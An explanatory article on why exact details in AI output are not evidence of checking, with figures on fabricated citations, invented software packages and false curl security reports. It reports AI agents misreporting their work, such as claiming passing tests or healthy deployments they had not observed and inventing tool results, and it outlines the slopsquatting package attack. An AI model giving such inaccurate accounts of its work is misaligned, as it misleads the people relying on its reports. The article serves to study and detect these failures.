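# Specific detail as a false signal of verification in AI-generated technical claims

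## What is the difference between a precise detail and a checked one?

AI systems that answer questions or write software include many exact items in their output, such as page numbers, dates, version numbers, line numbers, test counts, and the DOIs that identify journal articles. A *specific detail* is an item of this kind that is exact enough to be checked by itself. Some specific details come from a file or web page that the system has just opened. Others come only from what a language model (the text-predicting program at the core of such a system) retained from its training, and these may be wrong or name things that do not exist. Both kinds are written in the same way, and readers tend to take the exactness as a sign that somebody checked.

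In an invented example, a programmer asks a coding assistant why a web server keeps crashing. The assistant edits some code and replies that the crash comes from `parse_header()` in `src/http/parser.c`, line 412, that version 2.8.3 introduced the bug, and that all 147 tests pass after the fix.

An assistant can write a reply full of precise details without having checked any of them. Checking each detail requires its own *observation*, meaning something that a tool returned to the system during the task, such as a file's contents, a search result or a test log. The precise details make the reply read as if the assistant had the file open, and perhaps it did, but it could have written the same reply without opening it.

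| Detail in the reply | Observation it would require |
|---|---|
| `src/http/parser.c` exists and contains `parse_header()` | A directory listing and the file's contents |
| Line 412 | The file's contents with line numbers, from the programmer's own copy (the fix may have shifted the lines) |
| The crash comes from there | A trace of the function calls in progress when the server died, and ideally a run in which changing that code alone stops the crash |
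| Version 2.8.3 introduced the bug | The version history, or a run of 2.8.3 and of the release before it |
| 147 tests, all passing | The log of a full test run that started after the last edit |

The causal row is the hard one to check. Opening the file can show that `parse_header()` is at line 412 without showing that it has anything to do with the crash. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which compared coding agents' reports with records of what the agents had done, describes a real case. An agent blamed silent audio on the function `createMediaStreamDestination()`. The function exists and the program did use it, but nothing the agent had observed isolated it as the cause.

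### Four questions

So "is this detail any good?" is too blunt a thing to ask. It breaks up into four questions:

1. *Existence*: does the thing named exist? Is there a `parser.c`, and was there ever a version 2.8.3?
2. *Correctness*: is the detail true? Does the function really start at line 412?
3. *Support*: if the claim cites a source, does the content of that source establish the claim?
4. *Observation*: did the system get the detail from something a tool returned during the task?

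(The invented reply cites no source, so support does not arise. It would if the assistant had added "see the 2.8.3 release notes".)

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinctions for systems that retrieve documents and then cite them. It separates citations of documents that don't exist, false statements, real documents that don't support the statement, and accurate citations that played no part in producing the answer. Requiring that the system used a document is stricter than requiring that it observed one. For example, a system asked for the capital of Germany may produce "Berlin" from its training, then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. The system did have the document but didn't base its answer on it, and nobody can tell this from the output, which is identical either way.

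A detail is *fabricated* if it names something that does not exist or reports something that did not happen, such as a test run that never started. (The word implies no intent to deceive.) A citation is *misattributed* if the source is real but does not contain what the citation credits to it. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) points out that an author who cites a work asserts both that it exists and that it contains what the author claims. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that small groups can host themselves, credits an earlier framework, CiteTracer, with separating the check for existence and the check for support into two steps.

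The two failures are worth separating because they have different causes and look different to a reader. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for single fields of a bibliography entry. It labels a value "fabricated" if it has no source anywhere, and "substituted" if it belongs to another real paper or to the wrong version of the right one. A fabricated value suggests that the model made something up, while a substituted one suggests that the system fetched the wrong record. Clicking a DOI is enough to expose one that leads nowhere, but if it opens a real article on a neighbouring subject, the reader may not notice the error without reading the article.

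Fabrication in software work can go well beyond a single wrong number. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) includes an incident in which an agent caused a crash in data-file parsing and then produced a false Git commit history, the record of who changed what and when. This is uncomfortably close to the claim "version 2.8.3 introduced the bug".

### Where a detail comes from

In *pretraining*, a language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *post-training*, developers then adjust the model with example answers, human preferences or rewards until it answers questions usefully instead of just continuing a text. It still writes one token at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it, so it can write a precise detail without having looked it up.

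A language model can always produce a specific date when asked for one, even if it hasn't learned the correct one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Each answer is exact to the day, but at least two had to be wrong because they all differ, and in fact all three were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. These answers were *closed-book*, meaning the model relied only on its training, without search, tools or supplied documents.

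Tools give a model more information to work from. A tool is a function that the software around the model can run, such as a web search, a file reader or a command line. Engineers call that software the harness, and *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) calls a model together with its harness an agent. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *How tool use works*, the model writes a structured request but never runs the operation itself. The harness or a server runs it and adds the result to the conversation, where the model can use it as it continues writing.

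In the parser example, the model would ask to read `src/http/parser.c`, the harness would paste the file's text into the conversation, and the model would continue with line 412 in view. That makes a correct line number far more likely, but the resulting sentence could look the same as one written without reading the file. In the worked example from OpenAI's *function calling* guide, a program returns the temperature 25 and the unit C, and the model writes that the weather in Paris today is 25C. A model with no weather tool could produce the same sentence.

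An agent's output can also contain a tool request even though the tool never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 faulty runs of proprietary models in which no tool call took place. In 462 of them, the model had written its request and its final answer in one go. The harness prioritized the final answer and ended the episode before the tool could run, so the answer contained the result the model expected. Both the models and that particular harness contributed to this failure. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, issued tool calls in 61% of its runs in that harness and in 93.5% when it had a built-in format for calling functions.

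A tool call can run and still return nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a tool call for each of 1,024 questions and made every result unusable. In their hypothetical example, a query for a bank balance returns the status "ok" and the characters `#Zx!!` instead of the balance. An honest reply would report that the service returned an unreadable value, while a fabricated one would state that the balance is $4,182.30. In their tests, the model called the tool every time, but in a minority of cases it asserted a value without any warning. The fact that an assistant called a tool is therefore weaker evidence of checking than what the tool returned.

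### Right without looking, wrong after looking

Details that an AI assistant has not checked are often correct. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, read conversations from 2023 and 2024 between programmers and a chat assistant that had no tools. Some users gave it the web address of a data file and asked for a program to analyse the file. The assistant could not open the address, so it had to guess the column names. It guessed correctly for the Titanic passenger list, a dataset that appears in many tutorials. For a more obscure weather file, it wrote code that used columns called Month, Day and Hour, but the file had none of these and kept its times in a single column.

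The assistant had seen neither file. One set of names was correct and the other was made up, and the user learned which was which when the program stopped with an error. The assistant then suggested that the user check whether the data had loaded properly. A detail from memory is sometimes likely to be right, particularly when it concerns something as famous as the Titanic data, but it is still unchecked. A remembered detail about `src/http/parser.c` in a private codebase is much less likely to be right.

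Checking a source does not guarantee that a claim is true either. If the assistant had taken "2.8.3" from a web page that the developers later corrected, the version number would be wrong even though the assistant had read a real page that supported it. Wallat and colleagues also note that a document with false content can lead to a wrong answer with an accurate citation.

A more common mistake in software work is checking the wrong thing. One agent in the records that Yang and colleagues studied pushed a fix and then described the live service as "deployed and healthy". The healthy result came from an older version of the code. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, includes a similar case. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its finished program produced the required output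 in both development cases, but the finished file differed from every version it had run. For the 147 tests, the equivalent would be to run the suite, see it pass, and then change one more line.

Another agent in the study by Yang and colleagues created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The directory listing available to the agent showed 10.

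An unchecked detail can also look like an observation because of how it reached the agent. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes an agent that reaches a conclusion partway through a long job, never checks it, and saves it to a memory store. The store later returns the note as a tool result with a record number and a timestamp, so it looks like something the agent looked up. The agent did look it up, but the *provenance* of a detail, the record of where it came from, has to go back past the latest lookup to the inference or memory that the note began as.

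### What the reader has to go on

A detail can be worded precisely without having been checked. Checking is part of the process that produces an answer, and readers of an AI system's answer usually see only the wording.

This holds even for wording that most suggests a process, such as a confidence interval, which normally comes from a calculation on data. In tests of an assistant for metal 3D printing, *AgentAM* (2026) found replies in which the language model had made up a tool result and presented the values as real output, among them a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a 90% confidence interval from 1.28 to 1.54 and a goodness of fit of 0.87. Explicit statements about checking can also be false. In one of the conversations that O'Brien and colleagues read, a user asked the assistant to test its code if it could. The assistant had no means of running code, but its reply described the code as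 already "tested against another website".

Readers also cannot infer from the accurate parts of an answer that the rest is accurate. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) describes a session in which Anthropic's model Fable 5 helped prepare that paper. The model gave accurate tables of results from the experiment's files but also made three unsupported claims about how the study worked, with no obvious difference in tone. Sánchez noticed only because the claims did not fit the design of the experiment. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but it is consistent with what Yang and colleagues found in a sample of 435 work reports by coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports, and in the cases they describe, such claims often appeared alongside genuine edits and passing tests.

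Current coding agents do run tests, some of them very regularly, so none of this means that "all 147 tests pass" is probably false. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, ran the test suite before the final message in all 288 steps. The evidence for this came from the tool calls, not the messages. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) likewise compares an agent's closing message with its command log, and counts the runs in which the agent claims that tests passed but the log contains no test run. A programmer who has such a log (called a *receipt* if it was made by the software around the model rather than by the model) can check the claim about the 147 tests in a few seconds, instead of having to run them again.

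## How often do models invent references?

References are among the easiest specific details to check, because public indexes list most academic papers. Researchers have measured how often references are fabricated in two ways. When they ask language models for references without letting them look anything up, more than half of the answers can name papers that don't exist. In the reference lists of published papers, at most about 2% of entries are fabricated, and usually far fewer. These rates measure different things, so quoting one in place of the other can easily give a figure that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

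### References from memory

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 69 passages from published biomedical papers. Each passage had one reference removed, and the models were asked to supply it. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and had no web search. Each model had to give the reference's title, authors, journal and year, along with either a DOI or its number in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

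A program then searched for each title in four indexes (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar). It ignored case, punctuation and small differences in wording, so that a typing error would not make a real paper count as fabricated, and the group reviewed the candidate matches by hand. A reference counted as fabricated if its title matched no paper in any of the indexes. A real paper passed even if it was irrelevant or was not the reference the group had removed.

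| What the model gave | Share of 24,518 responses |
|---|---|
| A real paper, with an identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
| A real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| A paper that none of the four indexes contains | 55.4% |
| No reference, because the model declined | 1.7% |

In one of the mismatched references, a model gave the exact title of a real study on fat tissue and heart disease but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

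Even when the identifier led to the right paper, the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time, though the journal and year were nearly always correct (97.1% and 95.8%). When the list was wrong, the model typically had the first author right and made up the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in only 28.7%. A reader who clicks the DOI and arrives at the right paper has confirmed that it exists, but hasn't checked the names. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field.

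The 55.4% is an average over a very mixed set of models, and it would change if the group had picked different ones. The rate for single models ran from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model that never once produced a real paper with a working identifier. For the five models first released in 2026, it was 35.3%. (In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, but they used a different task, so the match between the two 55s is a coincidence.)

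The lowest rate also needs careful interpretation, because Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52.1% of the time, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. Of the references it supplied, 21.3% were fabricated. Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined, and 13.0% of its references were fabricated. For the same number of requests, Opus therefore produces slightly fewer fakes than Sonnet, but each reference it returns is more likely to be fake. Among the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time, and the rest declined in fewer than 3% of responses.

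There are reasons to think that the overall rate is high compared with ordinary use. The prompts demanded every bibliographic field, which people don't always do, and the set includes small models that few researchers would choose for writing a paper. The choice of passages may matter too. In 50 of the 69, the reference that the group removed was itself a fabrication that had got into print. Those passages could be unusually hard to find a real source for. (The models hardly ever reproduced the published fake. When they fabricated a reference, they generally came up with a new one.)

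A model might also invent fewer references if it were explicitly allowed not to give one. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked models which article of a data-protection law covers a given matter, and every prompt let them reply that no such article exists or that they were unsure. Half of the questions concerned the GDPR, the European Union's law, which has 99 articles and is widely discussed online. The other half concerned Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which has 43 articles and is discussed much less online.

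When asked directly for a GDPR article, all three models that Alrajeh tested (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B) named the right one 94% to 100% of the time. On the Saudi law, they were right 7% to 40% of the time and gave a wrong article in 60% to 77% of responses. Asking in English or Arabic made little difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss models also appear in the biomedical study, where they fabricated 78.6% and 89.2% of references. A model family can thus be almost always right on one kind of citation and usually wrong on another, and a user who has only tried it on the GDPR would not know to expect those errors.

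The option to decline helped least on the questions the models were most likely to get wrong. Some questions were traps with no valid answer. The models correctly declined to name an article in 89.3% of the GDPR traps but in only 50.0% of the Saudi ones. They did worst on deadlines that appear in the Saudi law's implementing regulations but not in the law itself, such as the 72 hours for reporting a data breach. They named an article of the law in six of the nine responses about these deadlines.

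Alrajeh calls all of these wrong answers fabrications. Most would be hard to recognise because the models cited real articles of the Saudi law that were about something else. When a correct article existed, 40% of the wrong answers were within three articles of it, and the most common mistake was to be off by one. The models also gave 91% of the wrong citations a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1, so hiding low-confidence answers would have left nearly all of them in place. The samples are small, since limits on free accounts stopped the collection at 372 of 720 planned responses, with just 55 from Gemini, but the gap between the two laws is large enough to hold despite this.

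### References in print

Topaz and several of the same colleagues had already examined how many fabricated references reach print, in an audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. The audit covered about 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and the 97.1 million references in them that had a PubMed number, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

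CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the group distinguished fabricated references from mistakes. The program fetched the record for each PubMed number and compared it with the citation in the paper. For example, a paper might cite a 2024 study of kidney stones but give the number of an article about dental implants. If the kidney-stone study appeared elsewhere in the indexes, the group assumed someone had pasted the wrong number and called it a reference error. If no index contained the study, the group called it fabricated. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the group also used an AI system to set aside harmless differences, such as informally shortened titles.

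This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most of the affected papers had only one or two, though one on urinary surgery had 18 among its 30 references. CIDRAP reports that each of the 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject, named real urologists as authors and had a believable publication year.

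The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have been published. The timing suggests that language models caused the rise, but the audit could not establish this. Paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, may account for part of it.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from four collections. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, host preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. The fourth was a sample of journal articles from PubMed Central. The group searched for each title in two large indexes, used a language model to remove items such as news articles and to repair badly extracted titles, and then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

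Some real references still match nothing after all this, because of misspellings, obscure reports or garbled files. Zhao and colleagues note that the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022. They treat that level as the background of ordinary error and count only the excess above it, much as epidemiologists estimate excess deaths, without trying to decide which unmatched references are fake. This works if ordinary errors have stayed about as common as they were, which nobody can observe directly. The excess is larger in papers and fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which gives the method some support.

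By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The group estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, but its data stop in August, when the excess was about 12,700 a month. The annual figure assumes that the trend continued until December, so its last few digits mean very little.

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their estimates for it differ about twentyfold. Topaz's group found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. It checked about 39 references per paper on average, so roughly 0.013% of references were fabricated, compared with the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate. Much of the gap is probably because Topaz's group only checked references with a PubMed number, which excludes any made-up reference without one. The group found that 91% of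 the references it flagged were really fake, but it didn't check how many fakes it had missed, so its count is best read as a minimum.

Both audits have another weakness, which will get worse. They treat a Google Scholar entry as evidence that a paper exists, but Google Scholar also creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if several papers consistently cite it, so a fabricated reference would pass if enough authors had copied it.

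### Why so few reach print

A fabrication rate of 55% among model answers is about 140 times the rate of 0.39% among arXiv references. Moderation and peer review explain very little of this gap. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations submitted to arXiv get past its moderation. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained in the published versions. Together, moderation and peer review might remove a third of the fabricated citations.

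The rest of the difference must arise before submission, and most of it is probably due to different denominators. In the closed-book tests, a model wrote every reference. In published papers, authors took most of the references from their own reading, reference software or other papers. Some authors used a model with search, which invents references far less often. Others used a model without search and then deleted the references they couldn't find. Zhao and colleagues regard the rates from closed-book tests as an upper bound because the tests leave out the person who might catch the error.

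A rough calculation suggests that a small amount of unchecked copying could produce these rates. If a model fabricates 35% of its references, as the 2026 models did in the biomedical test, authors would need to have copied about one reference in ninety from it without checking to produce arXiv's 0.39%. For SSRN, it would be about one in eighteen. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the increase comes mainly from many papers with a few bad references each, and much less from a few papers full of them. The librarian Aaron Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers from another audit, *GhostCite*, in which 41.5% admitted to copying bibliography entries without checking them.

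### Court filings

The best-known fabricated references are legal. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge sanctioned them and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

One of the made-up decisions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from a federal appeals court in 2018. The judge attached a copy to his ruling as a warning, with a watermark against citing it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then added the full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer who searched either database for *Varghese* could have found it.

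Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations since April 2025. The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It held 2,334 as of 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

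The quarterly figures have started to fall, and they are more informative than the total, which can only rise. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. That is plausible, but the fourth quarter was unfinished and cases tend to reach databases of this kind late.

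Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts 2,334 decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. Usually this means fake citations, but it can also mean other AI-generated arguments, and in a few cases nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The count has no denominator, so it doesn't give a rate. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, while UNC Law Library finds it chilling that the count includes only people who got caught and whose judge wrote about it. Both can be right. People without a lawyer account for about 60% of the American cases and lawyers for the other 40%, so legal training evidently doesn't guarantee that someone looked the case up.

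### Penalties

arXiv allows authors to use AI as a tool but holds them responsible for the result. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, spelled out the penalty for a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked the model's output. As 404 Media reported, his examples included hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the chatbot. The authors get a one-year ban, and after that a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them.

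arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and only some of them then need peer review first, typically for three papers. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program and through readers' complaints. It normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible, but it would not suspend a collaboration of thousands because one member posted a bad manuscript.

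arXiv's moderators also had about twice as many submissions to read in September 2026 (40,363) as two years earlier, and from 1 October arXiv tightened its limits on how much each author can submit (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The limits address AI-driven volume in general and aren't a penalty for fake references.

Journals and book publishers can correct or retract work that contains invented references. Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and a journal article that it retracted when 12 of 14 references reportedly did not exist. But at the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). The audit's authors want journals to check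 references automatically before peer review, which would be a small burden compared with a retraction. Some courts have also moved toward requiring checks. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

### Real references that don't support the claim

All of the large audits check references by looking them up, so they test whether a reference exists, not whether it supports the claim it is cited for. A misattributed reference with the right title and identifier passes every check that Topaz's group and Zhao's group ran. The closed-book study didn't assess support either, so the 30.9% of references it counted as verifiable includes any real paper that a model named, whether or not the paper supported the passage.

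Court records partly show what the audits miss, because a judge can read the cited opinion. In a review of court incidents up to December 2025, Social Science Space found that fabricated citations were the most common type, with misrepresented precedents and false quotations also frequent. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* sorts false legal citations into five types. A database lookup can catch cases that don't exist and citations whose case name doesn't match. Catching the other three types, which include misquotations and real cases that don't stand for what the brief claims, requires reading the opinion.

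Neither audit has a comparable count for science. Zhao and colleagues think real citations that don't support the attached claim are more common than invented titles, but their method can't measure how common such citations are.

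## How often do models invent software details and tool results?

Invented software packages are easy to count because public registries list the real ones. Packages are reusable code that programmers share, mostly through PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When language models write code without looking anything up, roughly 4% to 5% of the packages they name don't exist. No public registry lists what a program does when it crashes or what an AI agent did ten minutes ago, so the evidence on false claims about those comes from one open-source project's unusually candid records and a few evaluations that compared what agents said they had done with their logs.

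### Package names

The best-known measurement of invented packages is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025), in which 16 models from 2023 and 2024 wrote 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models (those whose weights anyone can download). The models invented 205,474 different package names. Churilov (2026) repeated the measurement on newer models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.

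In April 2026, Churilov asked five models the same set of about 40,000 programming questions. A program extracted the package names from the answers and checked doubtful ones against the live registries. A name counted as invented if no package had that name when the model wrote it.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package | Responses with no usable code |
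|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst of the five models on one measure and best on the other. It gave no usable code for nearly a third of the questions, and a response without code can't contain an invented package.

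DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model in the test, is now level with the commercial ones. But none of the five beat GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the original study, whose rate was 3.59%. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, since GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning and none of them could search a registry, as a coding agent can. It may also favour them, since the questions have been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have been trained on them.

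The rate of invention also depended on the source of the question. For questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, 2% to 3% of the mentions were inventions, compared with about 5% for questions written by a language model.

Even a simple lookup can go wrong. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, about a quarter too high, and the most common error was mistaking correct code for an invention. For example, the line `import yaml` loads the Python package PyYAML, so a program that expects a package called "yaml" will wrongly flag working code. The command `pip install yaml`, however, fetches whatever package has exactly that name.

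### Why a repeated false name is dangerous

If nobody has registered the invented name, a programmer who tries to install the package gets an error message and loses a few minutes. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name on either registry, and neither reviews first uploads. An attacker can therefore ask a model many programming questions, note which nonexistent packages it suggests, and upload malware under those names. A programmer who later gets the same suggestion and runs the install command will install the attacker's code.

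Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack *slopsquatting*, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). In older attacks, the attacker had to guess how programmers would mistype a popular name. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that a slopsquatting attacker can instead collect models' output at scale and pick the false names that appear most often.

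This works only if names recur, since a name that a model produces once for one odd question is of no use to an attacker. In the original study, 81% of the invented names came from just one of the 16 models. In the newer test, however, Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented. They make up under 5% of the 2,282 different false names, but they account for 2,699 mentions, which is about 42% of all the invented mentions in the test. A short list would thus cover a large part of what programmers actually see, whichever of the five models they use. (Each model answered each question once, so these figures describe recurrence across questions and models. They don't show how often a model repeats a name when someone asks the same question again.)

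Over half of the 104 names are one character away from a real package. Four are in a namespace that an organisation controls, so no outsider could register them.

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public from the end of April to early November 2026, which made it possible to check whether attackers were taking advantage. In that time, people registered one of the 104 listed names and 24 of the 2,178 unlisted ones, or about 1% of each. The test was too small to detect anything but a large effect of publication. The contents of most of the new packages are unknown, and defenders may have registered some to keep the names from attackers, but at least one contained malware before npm removed it. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

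So the attack is real, but attackers don't seem to be registering many of these names. On these figures, a programmer who tries to install an invented package will nearly always just get an error.

A package name that exists may still be the wrong one. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, including `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula` and `haystack`. A registry lookup passes all of these, so the detector also used a classifier that judged each package by its name and registry record. Only 76% of the runs on 300 prompts were clean. This figure isn't comparable with the roughly 97% in Churilov's test, because Raj and Sahu used different models, chose their own prompts and counted lookalikes as well.

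### False bug reports

Counts of invented version numbers, function parameters and vulnerability numbers are harder to find. A parameter may exist in one version of a library and not in the next, so checking it against a single list isn't enough. But the maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have published many security reports they received that contained such details and turned out to be false.

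One of these reached the project in May 2025 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) described a way for a malicious server to corrupt curl's memory. It named the affected version, 8.13.0, and included code for the server and output from GDB, a tool for inspecting crashes. According to this output, the program crashed in the function `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame` at the address `0x00007ffff7e3b120`, and one of the processor's registers held `0x4141414141414141`.

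The register value fits the story very well, because 41 is the code for the letter A and the malicious server sends long runs of As. An expert would expect to see this value if the attacker's data had overwritten memory. The function name is also plausible, because curl can use a library called ngtcp2.

But the function did not exist in curl, and the GDB session was fake, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report. In hindsight, it contained a few hints that it was fabricated. The crash appears under the heading "Expected Output", an odd label for something that has already happened. The patch for the server also identifies two versions of a file as `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`, which look more like placeholders than real identifiers.

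Stenberg, under the username bagder, keeps a public list of such cases titled *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which had 36 entries by November 2025. The first concerns CVE-2023-38545, the real number of a serious curl vulnerability, so a reader who looked up the number would have found it. Another gives an exact location for a supposed flaw, `lib/ws.c:1287`.

That report stated that all the technical details had been verified by manual testing and code review. It said that curl copied a key into a 40-byte buffer without a proper length check. But the code excerpt in the report includes a check just before the copy, and by the report's own calculation the key is only 25 bytes long. The accompanying test could not have exposed the mistake, because its server reported the vulnerability as triggered whenever a program sent it a WebSocket key, which happens in every normal WebSocket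 connection.

To stop these reports, Stenberg announced in May 2025 that every reporter would have to say whether they had used AI, and that the project would instantly ban anyone who submitted AI slop. He added that curl had not yet received a single valid report made with AI help. According to Brockmeier, the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI, and banned users could open new accounts.

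The number of reports rose from 86 in 2024 to 140 in the first eleven months of 2025 (Stenberg (2025), in *Daniel's week*). By early 2026, Stenberg estimated that only one in 20 or 30 reports described a real security flaw, compared with one in six before. At the end of January, the project stopped paying for reports. It had offered between $500 and $10,000 for each vulnerability, which he thought explained why reporters labelled everything critical. The project also moved its reporting to GitHub, but regretted this and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*).

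### When the reports became true

The quality of the reports then improved within weeks. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, nearly all of them involved AI, and 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI. By late May, the project was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg described unprecedented pressure on its maintainers in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The pressure now came from the large number of credible reports.

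Ending the rewards may have put off people who were only after the money, but in early February Stenberg saw little sign that it had made a difference. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, which curl's decision can't explain. Better AI tools are therefore more likely to be the main cause, although his poll of maintainers was informal.

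The newer reports still overstate their findings. In May, an AI analysis of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but only the AI had confirmed them (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). After some hours of work, the security team confirmed one of the five.

A larger batch arrived in November, from a service that Anthropic runs to scan open-source projects. The email announced 45 security vulnerabilities, and Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers made of them:

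| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 5 |
| A bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The wrong way round: the proposed fix would have created the flaw | 1 |

Whether this counts as a good result depends on the question. The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, but its label "vulnerability" was right in only 11%. (curl had recently raised its threshold for minor vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 might have counted a year earlier.)

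### What a reproducible test adds

The maintainers could not have used the amount of detail to tell the false reports of 2025 from the true ones of 2026, because both kinds were long and technical. Stenberg complains about the length of the true ones too.

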